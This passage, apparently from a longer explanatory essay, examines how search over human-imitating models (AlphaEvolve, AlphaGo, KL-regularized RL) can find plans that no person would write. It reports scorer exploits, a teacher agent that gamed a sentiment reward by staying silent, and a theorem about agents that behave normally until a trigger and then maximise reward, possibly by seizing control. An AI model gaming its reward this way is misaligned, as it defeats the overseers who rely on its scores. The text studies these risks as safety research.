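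Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. On a grid of 64 by 64 points, it found 112 points with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had found 110 and spent many months looking for 112, while AlphaEvolve took a few days, with advice from its users about the likely symmetry. On a problem about how a function overlaps with itself, a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars.

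The experience of Georgiev and colleagues fits the conditions for compounding. When they looked for cylinders that all touch each other, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs would have, because it gave credit for near misses. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that also used weaker ones, and they suggest that the weaker models added variety. A smooth score did not always lead to a solution. When AlphaEvolve searched for sets of points that contain no convex polygon with $k$ corners, it got down to a single forbidden polygon for every $k$ up to 8 but never to zero, perhaps because no such set exists.

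Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve excels at problems where the right combination of standard ideas exists but nobody has had time to find it, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new, deep insight. A blackmail plan combines standard ideas, so it is closer to the first kind of problem.

Counting samples from the model also understates the amount of selection. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that themselves search for a solution. Each program starts from the best object found so far, searches for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best object it finds. One call to the model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidates, and a thousand calls might test a billion, which is about 30 bits of selection. The human-like prior covers the programs the model writes, but the model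 never assigned a probability to most of the objects those programs find. If the ferry company's planner wrote an optimiser for fares, contracts and lobbying, its final plan could likewise be one that no person would write and that the model would hardly ever have sampled.

More systems of this kind appeared in the first three months of 2026, including CodeEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, all cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to construct grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden patterns.

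In all the AlphaEvolve-style systems, people decide how the system picks parents, how many variants it draws and which of them survive. *AgentDiscover* (October 2026) leaves these choices to the language-model agent, while a verifier scores the results. It also clears the agent's context from time to time, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas. A developer who fixes the number of rounds and variants can at least work out how much selection the system applies. But once an agent decides when to branch, restart or write its own search program, no one has set the $n$ needed to calculate a bound.

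### How the search exploited its scorer

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried concerned how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. Their scorer computed the overlap by numerical integration, which checks a function at a limited number of points. Whenever AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it eventually found a highly irregular one that the integration misjudged, and got impossibly high scores. These scores were easy to recognize as errors because mathematicians had already proved that the constant in question is at most 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which the integration cannot misjudge. This restriction led to improved bounds on related problems.

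They saw the same pattern elsewhere and call it a cheating phenomenon. The search exploited scorers that tested a condition only at some points, and scorers that relied on the answers of cheap, unreliable language models. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, describes a more ordinary failure, in which the score rises slowly by chance without real progress. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its scoring function, so none of these failures involved tampering with it.

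Staged selection finds such flaws with far fewer samples than best-of-n. With the heavy-tailed error that left the best of a million plans no better than a random one, the largest error among 600 samples is typically about 30. Six ideal rounds of 100 also use 600 samples, but they reach the one-in-$10^{12}$ level, where the error is about a million. Once an early round keeps a plan that exploits the scorer, every later survivor must score at least as well, and soon only plans that exploit the scorer can.

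### Why plans in the world lack a checkable score

This much selection works in mathematics because a second check can be stricter than the first. For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues used a fast, approximate scorer alongside a slower one with exact arithmetic. The search produced sphere arrangements with tiny rounding errors, and a mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby. In another case, AlphaEvolve's results indicated that a set of allowed values was larger than the researchers had believed. This looked like another exploit, but the polynomials it had found revealed an oversight in their analysis. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the approach covers only parts of science that have evaluators, such as algorithms, proofs and code. Where the check is reliable, an object's improbability and the number of rounds needed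 to find it do not matter, because a valid arrangement of 593 spheres has no side effects.

A ferry plan has no such check. A simulator can score it quickly, but there is no exact model of the harbour board to test the winner against and no theorem to show that a forecast is impossible. Real results are a better measure, but they come slowly. If a plan takes five years to show its effect, six rounds take thirty years, even if the company could try all 100 variants in a round at once. The first round would also change the coast before the second began.

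Some decisions come closer to having a checkable score. AlphaEvolve has worked on scheduling in data centres and on the efficiency of training language models, where a machine can grade each proposal. Fares and advertisements also produce measurable results within days. If the ferry company tried ten versions of its commercial terms every week and kept the one that sold the most tickets, it would gain at most 3.3 bits of selection a week, or about 170 bits in a year. In practice it would soon run out of variants, and chance would decide many of the rounds, but the selection would act on real outcomes instead of forecasts.

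## What did search over human-imitating networks find in Go?

Go has a checkable score, unlike a ferry plan. The rules are exact, every game ends in a win or a loss, and a program can play out thousands of continuations per second without harming anyone. Go is also the best-documented case of a strong search that starts from a network trained to imitate people, so it shows how very unlikely moves fare when the scorer is good.

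AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

### How AlphaGo used human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can check every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes how the 2015 version of AlphaGo narrowed the search with two kinds of neural network.

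The policy network gives a probability to every legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. With its predictions averaged over eight rotations and reflections of the board, it predicted the human's move in 57.0% of positions held out from training, against 44.4% for the best earlier program. AlphaGo used a smaller, faster version with 55.4% accuracy. When the search used the 57.0% version instead, the program won only 5% of its games against the usual AlphaGo, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

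To get a scorer, they copied the policy network and improved the copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself. This self-play policy beat the human-imitating one in more than 80% of games. They then trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position if the self-play policy played both sides. Its training data came from 30 million separate games. In each game, the human-imitating policy played the first moves, the program made one legal move at random, and the self-play policy finished the game. The value network trained on the position right after the random move, so it learned to evaluate positions that a sensible player would seldom reach.

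The search runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation moves down a tree of possible continuations, at every position choosing the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried move $a$, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations through the position, $N(a)$ is how many of them tried $a$, and $c$ is a constant, which AlphaGo set to 5. The second term is a bonus that grows with the human prior $P(a)$ and shrinks as the move is tried more. At the end of its path, each simulation averages the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast playout to the end of the game, and updates $Q$ along the path. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits,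 because outliers affect visit counts less than they affect averages.

Silver and colleagues measured what each part of the program contributed on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning 79% of games. The human-imitating policy network rated 1,517 without search. The full program on one machine rated 2,890, close to Fan Hui's 2,908, so search added nearly 1,400 points. That gain depended heavily on the policy network, because the full search rated only 2,077 when a much cruder predictor of human moves replaced it.

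### How long an unlikely move has to wait

The search formula determines roughly how many simulations pass before the search first tries a move with a given prior. Suppose that all the familiar moves are equally good, and that the untried move starts with an estimate $g$ below theirs. A familiar move $b$ keeps getting visits until it has about $cP(b)\sqrt{N}/(cP\sqrt{N}-g)$ of them, where $P$ is the prior of the untried move. Adding these up over all the familiar moves gives

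$$cPN - g\sqrt{N} = c$$

The table solves this for $c$ = 5. A gap of 0.1 in value is 5 percentage points of winning chances.

| Prior of the move | Starts 0.1 above the familiar moves | Starts level | Starts 0.1 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 | 100 | 122 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 540 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 | 10,000 | 58,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | 1 million | 400 million |

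If an untried move with prior probability $P$ starts with the same estimated value as the other moves, the search first tries it after about $1/P$ simulations, the same order of delay as in sampling and the Levin bound. If its initial value is lower, the delay grows roughly with the square of $1/P$. If it is higher, the prior hardly matters. Some programs give every untried move an initial value of zero, the value of an even game, so they quickly try strange moves once all the familiar ones seem to lose, however rare the strange ones are in human play.

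Once the search has tried the move, the low prior matters much less. In the 58,000 case, a rival move with a prior of one half has about 29,000 visits by then. The new move needs an average lead of only about 0.026, or 1.3 percentage points of winning chances, to get nearly every further simulation and overtake the rival after 29,000 more.

A disappointing first result is a much bigger obstacle. If the first evaluation confirms that the move is 0.1 worse, the search tries it a second time only after about 200,000 simulations and a tenth time only after about 4 million. AlphaGo normally examined the replies to a move only after visiting the move 40 times. Any realistic search could therefore miss a rare move whose strength shows only several turns later.

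### Move 37

On move 37 of its second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down. The stone was on the fifth line from the edge, where convention called for a lower move. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer and went on to lose the game.

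The famous claim that the move had odds of 1 in 10,000 comes from DeepMind. Dean traces it to the documentary *AlphaGo*, in which the engineers look into the program and estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats the figure but describes it as the chance of the move "being used", which could suggest that AlphaGo itself had been unlikely to play it. Neither account explains the calculation. The number is presumably the policy network's output, which would make it the chance that a strong online player, rather than a top professional, would choose the move.

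A probability of 1 in 10,000 is also less unusual than it sounds. With 250 legal moves, most must have a very low probability. If 200 of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a human would still play one of the 200 on 2% of turns, or more than once in a typical game. Move 37 was remarkable because it was good, whereas nearly all such moves would be mistakes.

AlphaGo had the computing power to find it. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says AlphaGo used about the same hardware as in the Fan Hui match, 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, though *The Economist* reported more. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 playouts per second on each processor thread, so 58,000 simulations could have taken less than a second.

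This is less certain because the search adjusted the network's probabilities with a parameter of 0.67, which Silver and colleagues call a temperature, and it is unclear how the program applied it. If the program raised each probability to the power 0.67, as their notation suggests, a 1 in 10,000 move became very roughly a 1 in 1,000 move, and the search would have tried it after about 1,900 simulations. If the program raised each probability to the power 1/0.67, as is usual with a temperature, the move's probability fell to something like 1 in 500,000, and the search would have tried it only after about 100 million simulations, which would take more than a minute even at full speed. The paper also describes the 2015 program, which DeepMind had five months to change before the match.

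Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the move was not inevitable because the search might never have tried it, which is right for a short search. She also infers that the move's high value must have come from the value network, since the policy behind the fast playouts had learned only from human games. This does not follow, because the playouts start after move 37 is on the board, and human-like play from there could also have favoured AlphaGo. The value network was well placed to judge such a position, though, because it had trained on millions of positions that each followed a random move.

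### Move 78

AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game when Lee played move 78, a stone in the middle of AlphaGo's territory. AlphaGo replied badly and lost, its only defeat of the match. Google DeepMind puts the odds of Lee's move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

The search uses the human prior for the opponent's moves as well as its own. It rarely or never visits a reply that the policy network gives a very low probability of being played by a human, so a plan can look safe only because the search has not examined the one answer that refutes it. The search also spreads its simulations over many of its own candidate moves, so each possible reply gets far fewer than the totals in the table. This probably explains much of what happened, although DeepMind has not published the visit counts. Aja Huang, who worked on AlphaGo, said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness, which he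 linked to how the policy network guided the search.

A low prior therefore made AlphaGo slower to find good moves and worse at defending against them. It still found move 37 in time to play it, but apparently did not find Lee Sedol's move 78 soon enough to defend against it.

### Why weaker human moves guided the search better

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the human-imitating network supplied the priors than when the self-play policy did, even though the self-play policy won more than 80% of games between the two. The value network, however, worked better when they trained it on games of the stronger self-play policy. They write that the human-imitating network gave better priors presumably because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning favours the single best one. They do not report a test of this explanation.

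The table of waiting times suggests why variety would help. Suppose the move that looks second-best in a position is really the best. The search reaches it after about a hundred simulations if the human prior gives it a probability of 1%, but needs tens of thousands if self-play has sharpened the policy until that probability is 1 in 10,000. A wide human prior hedges against being too confident in good moves.

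*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports a similar problem in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program trained on self-play, not human games. The paper examined 8,648 puzzle positions where an intermediate layer of the network had found the winning move but the final output chose another. In 87.3% of these, the solution involved a sacrifice, which the final output usually replaced with a quiet move. The network's value estimate favored the position after the winning move in 97.0% of cases. Pushing the network's activations away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. Because the sample includes only positions where the network failed, the 97.0% doesn't measure how reliable its value estimates are in general, but it does show that a policy can give a low probability to a move that the value estimate would favor if a search tried it.

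Leela's training also shows how quickly a prior can change. The policy network learns to reproduce the share of visits that each move received in the search. If the search gives half its visits to a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, and the network learns this well, the next network's prior for that move in the same position will be near one half. DeepMind's later AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started from random play. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retelling, it beat the older version of AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training. With a reliable scorer and enough games, AlphaGo Zero did not need to start from human play.

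### Search that stays close to people

Some researchers want a program that plays well and still plays like a person, for example to teach or to cooperate. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, use the same search formula as AlphaGo for this. They build on a result by Grill and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that the visit shares $\pi$ which the search ends up with approximately maximise

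$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\pi(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

So the search behaves like a maximiser with a penalty for leaving the human prior $P$. The penalty weakens with more simulations, and a developer can strengthen it by raising $c$.

Unlike the KL divergence in the earlier sections, this one averages over the human prior instead of the new distribution. It therefore puts a large penalty on abandoning moves that people often play, and only a small one on adopting moves that they hardly ever play. Suppose there is one common move with a prior close to 1 and one rare move. The formula gives the rare move half the visits once its lead in value reaches $2\lambda$, whether its prior is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. With the earlier KL divergence, it would need a lead of $9.2\lambda$ in the first case and $13.8\lambda$ in the second. After a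 million simulations with $c$ = 5, $2\lambda$ is half a percentage point of winning chances. The formula describes only searches long enough to have tried the rare move, so a low prior still delays the move for a while.

Jacob and colleagues used only 50 search simulations per move. Their Go network, trained on professional games, predicted the professional's move 57.8% of the time without search. Search raised this to 58.5% at the best setting, $c$ = 2, but lowered it to 57.1% at $c$ = 0.5, which pulls the search less strongly towards the network's prior. In chess, the best setting raised accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated about 1,900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. With some settings, the search won more than 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better.

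It makes sense that a little search makes a program more human-like, since people also think ahead. Networks that only imitate have trouble with this. Jacob and colleagues note that they fall short of the people they learned from, and that in Go they had not got past a middling expert level even after training on top players' games. With only 50 simulations, the search could hardly have reached moves that people rarely play, because when its value estimates for the moves are equal, it tries only those with a prior probability of about 2% or more.

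They then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies around a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Their version allowed no talking. AlphaGo-style tree search doesn't work when moves are simultaneous, so they designed another algorithm, which subtracts the usual KL divergence from each player's reward. It predicted human actions as accurately as imitation did and played substantially better. Diplomacy is closer to the ferry company's situation than Go is, because success depends on several other people who are neither pure opponents nor under the program's control. A player who departs too far from what people do cannot predict or coordinate with them, so playing like a human is useful in itself in such a game.

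### How far from human play do the best moves lie?

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) starts from Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of chess players at a given rating. For each position, a conventional engine such as Stockfish scores the 16 moves with the highest probability under Maia-3, and a small trained network adjusts the probabilities. For players rated 3,000 and above, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 61.1% to 68.4%. A small part of that gain came from accounting for each player's personal style.

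In about 1.56 million decisions by players rated above 2,500, only 1 move in 640 fell outside the list of 16. Carlson's counts also show that players rated 2,800 and above chose Stockfish's first choice in about 49% of the positions he analysed. Much of the disagreement is ordinary variation, since Maia-3's first guess at a player's move is also wrong about four times in ten.

Carlson's design cannot show how often the best move overall is one people would rarely play, because Stockfish scored only the 16 moves on the list. AlphaGo's match gives one famous example in five games, but the games were not chosen at random and nobody published the priors of all the other moves. The evidence roughly suggests that a short search mostly reorders the moves people already consider, while a much longer search sometimes finds a winning move far down the list. These works don't measure how often that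 happens at a given strength.

Carlson repeated the experiment in Go. He took his prior from KataGo, an open-source program that includes a network trained to imitate players of a given rank and period. KataGo can also combine that network with its superhuman search to play in a human style. Adding scores from the search did not improve predictions of amateurs' moves, but it improved the fit for professionals by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and 2.2% for games from 2025. Carlson takes the similar gains to mean that professionals were already using calculation to find moves the search favors before AlphaGo. This does not show that their style stayed the same, because the imitating network is conditioned on the period and should already account for much of any change. SMARTmania reports that professionals have played better since programs overtook them. A human-like prior depends on when people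 wrote or played its training material, so a model trained on later games may no longer assign a low probability to a move that was novel in 2016.

### From moves to plans

Search works far better in Go than it would for the ferry company. The rules of Go determine every legal move, and a strange move can at worst lose the game, whereas blackmailing the harbour board can change who enforces the rules. AlphaGo's value network was also trained on 30 million finished self-play games, each with a certain result, but nobody has records of how ferry companies' plans turned out on millions of coasts. Even with these advantages, AlphaGo misjudged a position badly enough to lose a game. The company would discover an error of that kind only after it had carried out the plan.

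The simulator's speed matters just as much. If one forecast by the ferry simulator takes a minute, the 58,000 simulations that a 1 in 10,000 option may need would take 40 days on one machine. A planner that can run only 600 forecasts would usually not reach any single step with a prior below about 1 in 600, unless all the familiar steps looked worse than an untried one. That exception could well apply to a company whose ordinary plans all fail to deliver a worldwide monopoly.

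Unlike move 37, which was rare as a single step, the blackmail plan is rare only as a whole. Each of its 20 steps had a probability of one half in the earlier example, so AlphaGo's formula would try each one almost immediately. The human prior would not steer the search away from the plan at any step, and whether the search continued would depend on the scorer.

Jacob and colleagues' results show that the human-likeness of each step is a poor guide to the outcome. At some settings, a short search raised the program's win rate from 50% to more than 90% while making its individual moves slightly more like human moves. A reviewer who compared its moves with human moves one at a time would have seen no sign of the gain in strength.

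## Does a model trained only on human text give weight to plans no human would follow?

The calculations so far have treated a plan's probability under the model as the chance that a person would write that plan. For rare plans, the two can be very different. A language model learns from a finite amount of text and then gets requests that nobody has answered before, so some of the probability it gives to rare plans reflects limited information about what people would write. Selection uses all of the model's probabilities, including those that come from this lack of information.

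### Probability that comes from ignorance

Suppose a ferry company could raise traffic by breaching the sea wall and flooding the town, so that everyone has to travel by boat. No planner would propose this. Suppose also that a model's training text describes 1,000 ferry companies, none of which did it. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next company will. With only eight comparable companies, the chance would be 1 in 10.

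Training pushes neural networks in the same direction as this rule, though they do not use it. A model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. The loss is infinite if the model gave that text zero probability, but it rises only slightly if the model gives a little too much probability to something that never happens. If the model proposes the flood once in 1,000 plans and people never do, its loss rises by $-\log 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats per plan. Ordinary uncertainty about wording adds up to hundreds of nats over a page, so training barely corrects the error. But if the company draws 1,000 plans and scores them only by number of passengers, it picks the flood 63% of the time.

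This breaks a common safety argument, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Developers often train an agent to maximise a reward while limiting its KL divergence from a model that imitates people, hoping this also keeps the agent close to people. In the example, the KL divergence from human plans to the model's is only 0.001 nats. An agent that always floods the town has a KL divergence from the model of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which is within a limit of 10 nats. But its divergence from people is infinite, because people never flood the town.

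Training makes the model's distribution close to the human one on average over the things people do, which only weakly limits how much probability the model gives to things people don't do. Two distributions can also both be close to a third in KL divergence and still be far from each other.

Errors also compound in long tasks. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations people encounter, the simplest bound on its error over $T$ steps is $T^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to situations people don't encounter. For a 20-step plan and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 0.4. Where mistakes are easy to recover from, a better training method lowers it to $T\varepsilon$, or 0.02.

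### What changes after an unprecedented event

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction in their main theorem. It treats every computable hypothesis about how people act as a program, and a program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$. Programs that predict the data well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. An agent then maximises a reward $U$ while keeping its KL divergence from this imitator within a set limit.

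Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $x$, and let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. The theorem concerns the moment when $E$ happens. For any target $v$ below the highest achievable reward, some policy then expects to earn more than $v$, and its KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

Here $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant. (The 2024 paper divides this sum by $\log 2$. The version in bits follows directly from its proof.) The record of human behavior does not appear in the formula, so the bound is the same however safely people have acted.

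The proof takes any program that predicts people and adds a few lines that compute the action that maximises $U$ if $E$ has happened and otherwise run the program as before. The longer program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so earlier data cannot separate them. When $E$ happens, at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the imitator's weight is therefore on programs that predict reward maximisation from then on. An agent that starts maximising at that point incurs a total penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues. This bound holds for each sequence of actions, so a cap on density ratios would not rule the policy out either unless the cap were below $2^\Delta$.

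In the ferry company's case, $E$ could be the sale of its ten-millionth ticket. Every record from before that sale perfectly fits the silly hypothesis that managers behave normally until then and afterwards do whatever brings in the most passengers. An agent can imitate people until the sale without using any of its KL budget, then use the whole budget at once.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy can stay close to the human-like distribution, which is a problem only if such policies are harmful. Relying on earlier work, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that they plausibly are, because the surest way to keep a reward at its maximum may be to take control of whatever issues it.

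The size of $\Delta$ matters just as much. They call $d$ small, about the code needed for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements, but that could still be several hundred bits. At 300 bits, the switch would take 208 nats, and best-of-n would need around $2^{300}$ samples to find it, far more than any realistic batch of plans. An agent allowed 0.1 nats per token would accumulate 208 nats in about 2,000 tokens, so the theorem is more worrying for long-running agents with a per-token limit than for a company that keeps the best of 1,000 plans.

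### Why more data hardly helps

A larger record of human behaviour makes the imitator more accurate, but it fixes this only very slowly. In the formula, more data matters only because more of the simple events have already occurred, which makes $K(E)$ grow. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

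Their proof uses the simplest kind of event, the clock reaching a certain time. The number of recorded steps always reaches a power of two before it doubles, and identifying which power takes very few bits. After a million steps, the exponent is about 20, which takes about 4.3 bits to specify. After a trillion, it is about 40, which takes 5.3. A million times more data therefore adds about one bit to the description of the switch, apart from some encoding overhead. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

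A clock time is a strange trigger for a change in behaviour, and nothing shows that a real network gives noticeable weight to a rule like "behave like a person until step 1,048,576". But real networks also have to extrapolate to more ordinary kinds of new events, such as a harbour where every boat steers itself, and the theorem gives no estimate of how badly they would do so.

Other measures of distance work less well than KL as limits on an agent. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the company limits this distance to 5%, an agent can flood the town 5% of the time, even if its model perfectly copies humans who would never do so. A finite KL budget prevents this, because any plan with zero probability under the reference distribution must keep zero probability. But a Bayesian imitator gives almost every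 plan some probability, so this protection rarely applies.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this on Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open base model. The model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

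They first used the usual method, a fixed KL penalty on each token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then built a network that cannot exceed a total KL budget per conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

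The agents allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation of empty turns fits many replies into 256 tokens. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of their KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little, because the base model predicts that a transcript full of empty turns will continue that way. Complete silence would have exceeded the 10-nat agents' limit, but they used almost all of it to move towards silence.

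A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in one of every $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, although it is within 10 nats of the model.

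This is a guess, since nobody counted how often silence appears in the data. Web text includes blank forms and broken transcripts, so silence may be more common than it sounds. The comparison also fits an agent that is always silent better than the 10-nat agents, which were silent only some of the time. If an agent falls silent in half of its conversations and otherwise behaves like people, its divergence from them exceeds 10 nats only if people fall silent in fewer than about one conversation in two billion.

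The change made the teacher worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model used as the judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents in 85%. It also preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat ones 82% of the time. The researchers also doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to track total divergence, not divergence per token.

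*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its result is bad but not catastrophic, and that it doesn't confirm the whole argument. The theorem relies on high-reward policies being simple because they maximise the reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Solomonoff induction is also an unrealistic model of machine learning, and both Mixtral and the training were too weak for a direct test. The abstract of the July 2025 conference version still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

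A commenter on the LessWrong post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The commenter suggested checking text at several scales, because the silence looks normal token by token but a summary of the conversation would look odd. That might also catch the blackmail plan, in which each step looks ordinary. But the commenter did not know whether a model would give odd summaries a low probability, and thought it would need testing.

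### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about people gives it, rather than averaging the hypotheses. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability a person chooses the action instead. The table shows this for two invented hypotheses that fit a human planner's record equally well.

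| Next step | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a newer boat | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Cut fares | 40% | 45% | 42.5% | 40% |
| Flood the town | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Ask a person | | | | 10% |

The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and counts one as plausible if its weight is at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the correct hypothesis starts with weight $w$ and $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it always remains plausible. As long as it does, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. A cap on density ratios carries over in the same way, and Taylor's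 bound for quantilizers would then apply relative to the real person.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients according to four yes-or-no features, and a client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the travel agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients need a restaurant in three-eighths of the time steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a choice.

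In general, they prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The number of questions in $T$ steps is therefore at most a constant times $T^{2/3}$, so questions become rarer but may never stop.

The constant could be enormous for a real person. Any program that describes how someone runs a ferry company must be very long, so its starting weight $w$ is tiny and $\alpha$ must be even smaller. The imitator must therefore use a vast number of hypotheses, whose predictions will often differ. The proof also assumes that one of them is exactly right. Computing the imitator for anything like a language model is infeasible, and nobody has yet tested it as a base for reinforcement learning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues mention training several models and comparing them as a possible approximation, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be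 catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea, studying an agent that asks a mentor whenever its situation is too unlike those it has seen. They prove that both its average shortfall against the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, even if some errors are irreversible. They assume that someone can measure how similar two situations are and that what is right in one situation is roughly right in similar ones. Their bound on the average shortfall shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

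*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if, under any plausible reading of the safety rules, the action is too likely to break them.

Caution of this kind also reduces performance. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect their remedy to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" agents at best. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, because a system that can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour as well. Another replied that reward extends further, because people would reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken themselves. The ferry company also wants good plans that its managers would not have thought of, but the pessimistic imitator rules those out as well as the flood.

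### Is imitation safe without the optimiser?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that the imitator is not the dangerous part. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation, and training pushes imitators towards being indistinguishable from people.

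The argument is stronger for extinction than for control. Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, but people may have lacked the ability more than the will, so the record is little evidence of what a person, or an accurate imitation of one, would do if a plan that works were within reach. The argument also covers only extinction, not far less extreme harms such as the ferry company's blackmail.

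Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments for the opposite view, most of which describe some part of an imitator taking over the whole:

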